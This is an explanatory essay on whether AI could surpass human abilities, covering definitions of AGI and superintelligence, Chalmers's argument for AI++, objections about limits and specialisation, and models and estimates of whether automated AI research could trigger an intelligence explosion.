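# Whether AI could surpass human abilities, and whether societies can decide together what to do before it does

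## What it means for AI to surpass human abilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do work people need their minds to do. Machines have long beaten people at some of this work, such as chess and arithmetic. Several leading companies now say they intend to build systems that would beat everyone at nearly all of it. This raises the questions of whether AI could surpass people so broadly, and whether people could decide together what to do about it before it happened. An answer to one does not settle the other, since someone may think such systems are possible but agreement about them is hopeless, or doubt that they will come soon and still want a plan.

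Alan Turing, the British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, raised the worry that machines could surpass humans on BBC radio in the early 1950s, before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) said that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could sharpen each other's wits. He added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. This claim about control does not follow from the claim about ability without further steps.

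### From one task to nearly all of them

The weakest sense of "surpass" is superhuman performance at one task, which chess programs have achieved. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" framework, proposed by Morris and colleagues in 2023, which separates depth (how well a system does a task) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can do). A chess program has depth but very little breadth.

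A system is superhuman on average if its mean score over many tasks is higher than the human mean. This is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because a very high score on one task can offset complete failure on another.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual tasks a capable person can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures this against the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. These are drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test results. Each ability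 is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

That 57 hides a good deal. GPT-5 earned all 10 points in mathematics and all 10 in reading and writing, and none for storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) starts from the observation that in people a severe deficit in any one of these abilities usually impairs the whole person, so that general intelligence means being adequate across the board. Its remedy is to replace the plain average with a family of averages that has an adjustable exponent *p*. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, the total is

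*M*ₚ = [ (*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10 ]^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest abilities lower the total more, and as *p* approaches zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-5's ten scores therefore come to 57 per cent with the ordinary average and zero with the geometric mean. Which setting is fairer depends on whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Sometimes it can. A clerk who forgot everything overnight could still get by with a good notebook, but would be a poor choice to run a year-long project.

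Hendrycks and his co-authors state the limits of their definition. It excludes physical skills and specialised know-how with a market value, and it compares a machine with one educated person rather than with the pooled knowledge of all educated people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with specifying that comparison precisely, but finds that the definition does not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to know whether AI could do a job unattended.

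### How far beyond us is "super"?

Superintelligence is the strongest notion, and its definitions differ more than they seem to. In an early definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including wisdom and social skill. He left open what it would be made of and whether it would be conscious. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*, he defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

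The word "superintelligence" entered mass politics in October 2025 through the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which publicly called for a prohibition on developing it until certain conditions hold. The statement's introduction describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", but the call itself, which is the part people endorse, does not define the word.

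Another philosopher, David Chalmers, sets out a finer scale in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He uses "superintelligence" only for AI++.

| Definition | Compared with whom | How broadly | By what margin |
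|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: AGI | One well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Equal or better |
| Chalmers: AI+ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as a whole | Any |
| Chalmers: AI++ | The most intelligent human | Intelligence as a whole | As a human exceeds a mouse |
| Bostrom: superintelligence | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
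| Future of Life Institute: superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significant |

A system that was clearly but not vastly better than the leading specialist in every field would meet the Institute's description but fall far short of Chalmers's AI++. Even a sound argument that nothing could ever surpass us as far as we surpass mice would therefore not answer the Institute's concern. The most workable definition of superintelligence, which is close to the Institute's, is AI that clearly outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks.

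Critics have complained that discussions of superintelligence never define intelligence. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, makes this objection, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* counts three quite different conceptions of intelligence in his text. The objection is strong against treating intelligence as a single quantity that a machine might have twice as much of, which Chalmers admits his scale presupposes. It is weaker against definitions by task, because one can check who is better at translating a contract or designing a bridge without a theory of what intelligence is. Chalmers similarly stipulates that only behaviour counts, so a machine with superintelligent outputs qualifies whether or not it understands or feels anything. The phrase "essentially all" remains somewhat vague, since somebody must still decide which tasks to include and how many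 exceptions to allow.

### Faster, more numerous, or better at thinking

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways of being superintelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, compares them to three ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better ones.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Chalmers does not count speed alone as added intelligence, but it can matter enormously in practice. Someone who could do a year's thinking in a day would beat most rivals to an invention, even if those rivals could have had all the same ideas given more time.

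Having more minds is a weaker advantage than having faster ones. *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, describes a collective superintelligence as many smaller intellects whose overall performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Extra minds help when a job splits into parts that can be done side by side, but they also have to spend effort communicating. In an example from the reading-group notes, a person who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Groups do benefit from a variety of knowledge and approaches, although a single fast system might be able to vary its approach too.

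The history of science offers some evidence about how much adding researchers increases discoveries. Using four lists of significant advances, a commenter on the notes reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter had not put the data online, so the figure deserves little weight. Such a fall could mean that adding scientists brings diminishing returns, though others answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Under either explanation, discoveries would grow far more slowly than the number of researchers.

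Quality is the hardest of the three to picture. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people do things that no other animal does. More mice, or faster mice, would not produce a proof in geometry. *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important*, a discussion thread on the same chapter, contains the objection that a quality superintelligence may be only a radically faster human, since a person with pencil and paper can follow the steps of any computer program, very slowly. This may be right in principle, but somebody has to supply the program, and finding the right procedure is usually the hard part. A person also cannot, in any useful sense, do a calculation that would outlast their life by a million years.

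### One person, everybody together, and control

"All humans" in the Institute's wording could mean each human individually or all humans combined. Organised groups can do far more than even the cleverest individual. Companies routinely design and build airliners, for example, which nobody could do alone. A machine could therefore outperform every individual and still be less capable than a large laboratory, let alone all the world's laboratories together.

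Bostrom excludes organisations from his definition. He grants that a company or the scientific community can do what no individual can, but neither is an intellect, and in many fields both perform much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. According to the reading-group notes, organisations are also slow. When someone steals chewing gum from a shop, the chain responds no faster than the employee on the spot, and any cleverness the organisation has was put into its procedures months or years before. An AI system with the knowledge of a large organisation and the reaction time of one person would have an advantage over both, even if it reasoned no better than a good employee.

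Ability, deployment and power are also distinct. Ability is what a system can do when someone runs it and prompts it well. Deployment covers who puts it to work, at what cost and with what permissions. Power is what the system can bring about, which depends on money, machinery, legal rights and people willing to act on its output. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that their score does not directly predict automation or economic spread. Chalmers qualifies each step of his argument for superintelligence with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a disaster, a lack of desire or deliberate prevention.

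In his remark, Turing infers directly from machines' ability that they would gain control. That inference is plausible if people give capable machines a great deal of work and authority, or if the machines can get that authority for themselves. It fails for a highly capable system that nobody connects to anything. A machine can also have control without much ability, as when an operator lets a mediocre program run a power grid.

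### Three hard cases

A chess program that beats every grandmaster is superhuman at chess but cannot do anything else. AISafety.info uses this example to show why "virtually all domains" is the crucial phrase in Bostrom's definition. The program's limits are easy to see now, but chess once seemed like a good test of intellect, and Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as machines master such tasks.

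Suppose a system can prove theorems that no mathematician can prove, but cannot run a corner shop. Running the shop means remembering for months which supplier delivers late, guessing what customers will want and noticing when the till does not add up. These are intellectual tasks that ordinary people manage, so the system is neither AGI nor superintelligence. On the ten-ability test, which does not include running a shop, it would probably lose most of its points on long-term memory and planning. But if its one field were the design of new AI systems or weapons, the system could have very large consequences without meeting any definition in the table.

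A million copies of an average worker would have breadth but no unusual depth. On Chalmers's scale, each copy is AI but not AI+, and each might fall slightly short of a well-educated adult. Together they resemble a very large company, and Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excludes companies. They would count as a collective superintelligence only if their joint performance vastly exceeded anything that exists, and a million average people do not obviously outperform the several billion who already work. The copies would still have advantages over a human workforce. According to the reading-group notes, an owner could duplicate digital minds at will, the minds could share memories, and copies of one original could have the same goals. A million workers who never need to train a newcomer and never work toward conflicting goals might change an economy or a war without being superintelligent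 under these definitions.

### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

The term "superintelligence" gained a second, official meaning in the United States on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". The order, published in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same scope as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. A system therefore does not have to outperform any human to be covered by the new term. Trump said he made the change because "artificial" suggests something fake.

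Researchers had been using the word for decades to mean something that does not yet exist, and Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes the change as rebranding AI with an existing term of art. Both senses were used in Washington within a single week. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that two members of Congress planned to ban superintelligence, meaning one particular type of AI. If the word meant what it does in the order, their plan would ban all AI.

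The official meaning may still change. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the president's science adviser had until late November 2026 to propose a new legal definition. The order does not specify whether the proposal will become public, and only Congress can change the statute. The term has found little acceptance outside the government, as Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* reported at the end of that month, when Trump claimed that the financial regulator would soon make it mandatory. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said after a September summit that Trump and China's President Xi Jinping had agreed to use "super intelligence" for the technology. An American announcement of talks with China on "super intelligence" therefore refers to AI in general.

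## Why human ability may not be an upper limit

Chalmers drew up his scale of AI, AI+ and AI++ so that he could state the case for superintelligence in steps. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would then have to say which step was wrong. The argument that Chalmers gives has three premises:

1. Before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is such AI, there will soon afterwards be AI more intelligent than any human.
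3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon afterwards be AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice.

He qualifies each premise, and the conclusion that AI of this last sort will exist, with "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

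The third premise relies on the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this idea assumes implausible growth. But the conclusion that AI could clearly outperform all humans requires only a little more than the second premise.

### Copying a brain, or repeating evolution

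Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behaviour. He reasons that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will eventually be able to emulate it because it seems possible to simulate physical processes as closely as one likes. He defines human-level AI only by behaviour, so an emulation that behaves like a person would qualify. He concludes that such AI will exist unless something stops people from building it.

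Building a superhuman mind would not require understanding thought first. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing one requires complete knowledge of our own minds, but Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain by brute force and study the copy afterwards.

Philosophers have disputed every step of this argument. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Roger Penrose argued that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that even Penrose regards the brain as a mechanical system that depends on unusual quantum processes, which engineers could in principle use too. John Searle and Ned Block held that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Their objection does not affect a claim about behaviour. Chalmers sees little evidence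 for a strong form of dualism, in which a nonphysical mind that no artefact can reproduce steers the brain, but he cannot rule it out.

The timing is less certain. Chalmers, responding to the suggestion that the brain may be too complex to emulate, guessed that scientists would be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the remaining structure and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants" estimates were not science.

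Chalmers's other argument for the first premise is based on evolution. A process with no foresight produced human-level intelligence, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in this reasoning, which is that intelligence may be a freak result that evolution reaches on very few planets. Anyone asking how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on one of those planets, so our own existence is little evidence about the answer. Octopuses are some evidence that it is not so hard, because their intelligence evolved separately from ours. Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role because of this worry.

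The companies now building AI take a different approach from both of these, training artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. The two arguments give no reason to think that this method will work, but they do shift the burden of proof. Human ability comes from a physical organ, so anyone who thinks machines can never match it has to explain what the brain has that no machine could have.

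### From equal to better

Chalmers supports the second premise with the idea of an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve to get more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because parents have no easy way to improve it so that it produces more intelligent children. Software nearly always has room for improvement. If a learning algorithm produced a human-level system, its developers could refine the algorithm or train the system for longer.

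Brain emulation is the best argument for human-level AI but a poor route beyond it, because making a copy of an ordinary brain more faithful only brings it closer to an ordinary brain. Chalmers concedes this but thinks emulations would still help, because researchers could run them on faster hardware, modify them and learn from them how brains work. He also thinks that if AI is possible at all, people could probably reach it through a learning or evolutionary process, which they could extend directly.

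The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that every method eventually stops producing improvements. This may be true, but Chalmers points out that the second premise requires only that AI go slightly beyond the human level.

Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to producing the greatest intelligence possible. Evolution favours whatever leaves descendants, and a brain has to be fed, cooled and small enough to be born. McDermott granted that the least intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the most that can exist. The first species clever enough to build a civilisation would presumably build one before becoming much cleverer, so humans are probably closer to that minimum than to the maximum.

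The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord looked for a limit in the theory of computation, which holds that machines of the ordinary class cannot create machines of a more powerful class. According to Chalmers, this does not show that human ability is the limit, because ability varies enormously within the ordinary class. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to it, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near its upper end.

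### Speed, size, memory and copies

Bostrom and others also give physical reasons to expect that AI could surpass human abilities. Signals in optical fibre travel more than a million times faster than nerve impulses, which reach about 120 metres per second at most. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a processor goes through billions of cycles. A computer can also fill a warehouse, whereas a brain has to fit inside a skull. People can hold only a handful of items in mind at once and forget most of what they read, but anyone with the money can add memory to a computer.

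These physical advantages do not give a computer ability by themselves. The brain has tens of billions of neurons working at the same time, and a computer may need many operations to reproduce what one of them does. Speed also does not correct a bad program. These advantages matter once somebody has a program with human ability, because its owner can then run it faster and in more copies, which nobody can do with a person.

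Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He suggests that such a being would be about as far above us as we are above a dog, even if its way of thinking were no better than ours. This seems to conflict with his decision not to count speed as intelligence.

The cost of running copies of an AI system may fall quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three trends in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by roughly 11 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply it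 by ten billion, enough to run more copies than there are people for every copy of a system running today. Even if investment stopped growing, they expect the cost of a given AI job to fall to about a quarter each year, so a job costing $1 billion now would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that each of these factors is uncertain, and more advanced systems may each need far more computing power. The calculations also concern copies of an existing ability, so they do not show that a billion copies could do something that one copy cannot.

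### More than one scale

If there is no single scale of intelligence, it is unclear what it would mean for AI to be "beyond" us. A critic writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers does define them in the printed paper, but he assumes that such a scale exists.

Chalmers therefore restates his argument without the word "intelligence", using particular capacities such as programming or scientific reasoning. This saves the argument, but whether a gain in one capacity brings a gain in another must then be settled case by case. A machine might become enormously better at programming without becoming any better at waging war or making peace. The philosopher Daniel Dennett added that human concerns will distort any measure people devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something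 people care about, which is enough to make the conclusion important.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deny that human intelligence is general. In their view, evolution fitted us to the tasks that mattered for survival, and we mistake those for all possible tasks. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, who is bad at chess compared with computers. A program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have answered that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough time, memory or data to do so.

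Goldfeder and colleagues also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method is best for every problem, and conclude that specialised systems will beat general ones with the same resources. But the theorem covers all possible problems, most of which nobody will ever want to solve, so it does not prevent a machine from outperforming people at the comparatively few tasks that people do. If specialised systems do win, a company could put a hundred of them behind one interface, and its customers might not notice. The Carlsen example is actually evidence that human ability is not a limit. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want the field to aim for AI that learns to exceed humans at everything important.

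### Bodies, tools and institutions

In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology. A physicist without a laboratory, for instance, can do little experimental physics. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved considerably. Techne also varies more from person to person, so a machine would have to improve more to get from overtaking the worst-equipped people to overtaking the best-equipped. They therefore expect the transition to be prolonged, and infer that human organisations could control AI.

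Two of Chalmers's commentators made related points about bodies and culture. Chalmers answered that engineers can provide both, by giving the system a robot body and intelligent company, or by simulating its surroundings along with the brain. Software can also already use much of what humanity has accumulated, including databases, other programs and people who take paid work online. Jebari and Lundborg's point is therefore more about how fast machines might overtake us than about whether they could.

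Still, people have to provide the laboratory, the bank account and the staff, and they can refuse. Some experiments also cannot be sped up, however clever the experimenter.

### Tasks with ceilings

Nobody can beat a perfect player at noughts and crosses. If most important tasks were like that, and experts already did them almost as well as possible, no machine could do much better. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws on the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that many practical tasks involve uncertainty that skill cannot remove, so even very capable AI might not do much better than human experts. For example, no system could predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because there are no reliable data on everybody's feelings and circumstances from moment to moment.

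*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) tests a similar idea by simulating agents with five levels of intelligence in six scenarios and measuring how long each took to find every available improvement in capability. In the easiest scenario, the superintelligent agent was only about twice as fast as a baseline agent, however large the gap in intelligence. Raising intelligence from the second-highest level to the highest made agents at most 1.12 times faster. Chokepoints also reduced the lead. In a digital setting, they cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over a random agent from 77 times to 18, and its advantage over an ordinary baseline from 8.6 times to 2.8.

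These results limit the potential value of greater intelligence less than they seem to. Every agent in the simulation eventually makes the same discoveries, so intelligence can only save time. The simulation therefore can't test whether a more intelligent agent would discover something the others never would. Even the 2.8-fold advantage it does show would let a laboratory do almost three years' work in one.

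The best general reply is that the limit on performance differs from task to task. Chess programs now play far better than the leading grandmasters, who might once have seemed close to perfect, and nobody has identified a limit just above human ability in mathematics or engineering design. The objection is probably right about predicting crimes or elections, which means that even a superintelligence could not simply foresee what people will do. A sensible definition of superintelligence has to leave out tasks with no room for improvement.

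The technology used to build AI could also limit its abilities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) distinguishes the limits of intelligence itself from those of silicon chips and of neural networks. Even the best possible neural network might be much less intelligent than the best system that the same computing power could support. Progress could then stall far below what physics permits, and perhaps below human ability.

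### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, believes the AI industry is taking the wrong approach. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, learn mainly by predicting the next word of a text. In April, he told an audience at Brown University that such systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He wants to replace them with world models, which predict how an action would change the world, so that a system can plan by comparing the consequences of its options. At Davos in January, he cited the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars as evidence that success with language does not carry over to the physical world (Fortune, 2026).

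In November, LeCun used arithmetic to argue that text alone will never produce human-level AI, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At about three bytes per token, that comes to roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about the same amount of data through the optic nerves, at some 2 megabytes a second.

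The arithmetic only weakly supports that conclusion, because bytes measure raw data, and much of what a child sees barely changes from one second to the next. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still grow up with human-level intelligence. Driving is better evidence. LeCun said in Seoul in October that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, according to IT之家's *“AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*. But he acknowledged in the same remarks that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, which are intellectual tasks a machine can do without a body.

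*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises the related worry that AI has already absorbed most of what people have written, so further training on it will yield less and less. Genewein and colleagues think systems may get around this shortage by training on data they generate themselves by acting in simulations and in the real world. They note that AI has already produced, among other things, faster algorithms for multiplying matrices.

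LeCun disputes how and when AI will reach human-level intelligence. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to it. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reported that at a summit in India he doubted superintelligence was around the corner. Yet in Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, an undated interview, he hoped for human-level intelligence "within the decade" with some luck. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models, so he has a commercial interest in LLMs failing, as the firms he criticises do in their success. If he is right about LLMs, Chalmers's first premise could still come true, though perhaps later than those firms expect.

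### The exception for human choice

Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent superintelligence as a defeater, because that would make his argument trivial. A limit at the human level would refute a premise, whereas a war that destroyed the chip factories would be a defeater, because it would only stop people from using a capacity they had. He calls disasters and shortages of resources situational defeaters. Motivational defeaters are cases in which people do not want to build such systems, or use law, money or force to stop others from building them. Machines might also decline to build their successors, because their designers made them that way or because they saw no benefit to themselves.

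Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any. Prinz (2013) likewise reads him as claiming that AI++ is likely but not inevitable. A collective decision not to build superintelligence would therefore not contradict any of the argument's three premises, and someone can accept the whole argument and still vote for a ban.

Chalmers doubted that attempts to prevent AI from surpassing human abilities could succeed indefinitely. If the first AI above the human level were strongly disposed to create greater ones, it alone might bring them about, whereas existing systems might hold a later one in check. He once asked cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy, whether the American government might try to prevent such AI. They generally agreed that it would not, because holding back would make a foreign power more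 likely to develop it first.

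## Whether AI could speed up its own improvement

Chalmers's third premise, that AI somewhat better than us would soon lead to AI vastly better than us, goes back to an argument I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. In the passage Thorstad quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

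Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the successor designs one 5 per cent better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine improves on the one before, as Good expected, but none gets more than about 21 per cent above the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to the same word in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They argue that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of something else holds up the process. The outcome depends on whether the machines get better at finding improvements faster than the improvements get harder to find.

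### How one improvement could speed up the next

In modern versions of the argument, AI only has to do the work of the few thousand people who develop it at the leading companies, not beat everyone at everything. A company would run many copies of such a system to look for better training methods, data and code. It would use their discoveries to train a more capable system or to run more copies on the same chips. Either would increase its research capacity, so it could make the next discoveries sooner. It would not have to wait for new chips, which depend on years of construction and manufacturing.

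A small model shows when this loop speeds up. Let *A* be the level of the software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let *R* be all the research done so far. The model makes two assumptions:

*A* = *R*ʳ

d*R*/d*t* = *kA*

The exponent *r*, called the returns to research, is the number of times the software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. In the second line, automated research proceeds at a rate proportional to *A*, with constant *k*.

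To double *A*, the automated researchers must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling of *A* therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the doubling before it. But the software is now twice as good, so the research also goes twice as fast. Dividing one by the other, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. Below 1 it slows down, and above 1 it speeds up. With a first doubling of six months, the model gives these results:

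| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | Just over 3 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 20 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better. The rows barely differ at the second doubling, so an observer could easily fail to tell early on whether the process will fizzle out or explode.

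Taken literally, the model makes *A* infinite after a finite time whenever *r* is above 1 (about 55 months at *r* = 1.2), but nothing real grows this way. Thorstad cites a 1960 model that fitted the same type of curve to the world's population and predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

The model holds the number of chips fixed and assumes that AI researchers can do everything the work requires. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what could slow the loop in practice. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

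AI researchers have to test their ideas by running experiments on chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the little data available suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs in the same proportion. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small trials, and automated researchers might get better at it.

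Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, so the eight-day doubling in the table could not happen if each doubling required a new run. Developers can also improve a model they have already trained, but Chan and colleagues do not know how much improvement that would bring. Developers can get data on a program that makes training faster by testing it at once, while testing a new idea in biology may require a slow and expensive experiment.

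Tasks that AI cannot do are harder to assess, because there are no data on which ones will remain or how much they will matter. For example, if one person had to approve every experiment, that could hold up a million AI systems working around the clock.

Leaving out chips can also make the model too pessimistic about growth, because revenue from better AI buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this effect in a model of a whole economy, where research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops, one from technology to further technology and one from higher output to more research spending, together overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere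 leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as automation advances fast enough. But the simulation assumes that AI has already taken over all software research, which is the hardest part to establish.

### Is r above 1?

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of human researchers had been growing. Software had probably improved faster, which in their model is enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the research. They also thought developers could work around the shortage of chips and the long training runs, partly because better algorithms had already made experiments and training more efficient.

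Chan and colleagues rely mainly on later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and got central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are very wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 in one area, 0.38 to 2.71 in another and 1.07 to 3.21 in the third. Two of them include values at which progress would slow down.

Chan and colleagues average these results and assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. They calculate that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, so progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. Their calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, which is generous because, as they warn, extra researchers may duplicate each other's work. If doubling the researchers only doubled the speed, as in the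 simple model above, the tenfold acceleration would still take only about 23 months.

A more serious problem is that all the historical estimates come from years when the supply of chips was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on those chips, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed supply. But *r* might also be higher than estimated, because most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training and assume that enough mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Cunningham and colleagues use a rougher method. They assume that software efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, which puts *r* at about 1, the dividing line.

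The evidence therefore makes an *r* above 1 quite plausible, but it is too weak to rule out the opposite.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

People still do much of AI research, so a high *r* would not mean that an explosion had begun. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is now strong enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many tests. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

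- the returns to research, which they put at about 1;
- the proportional increase in research effort when AI gains one point on the index;
- the number of points AI gains when software efficiency grows about 2.7-fold, which they put at about 6.5.

The middle quantity therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make the company's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

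The actual effect seems to be smaller. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with a newer model. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high.

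They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that the effect of each point seems to be increasing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by AI that writes code for its staff had grown a hundredfold in six months.

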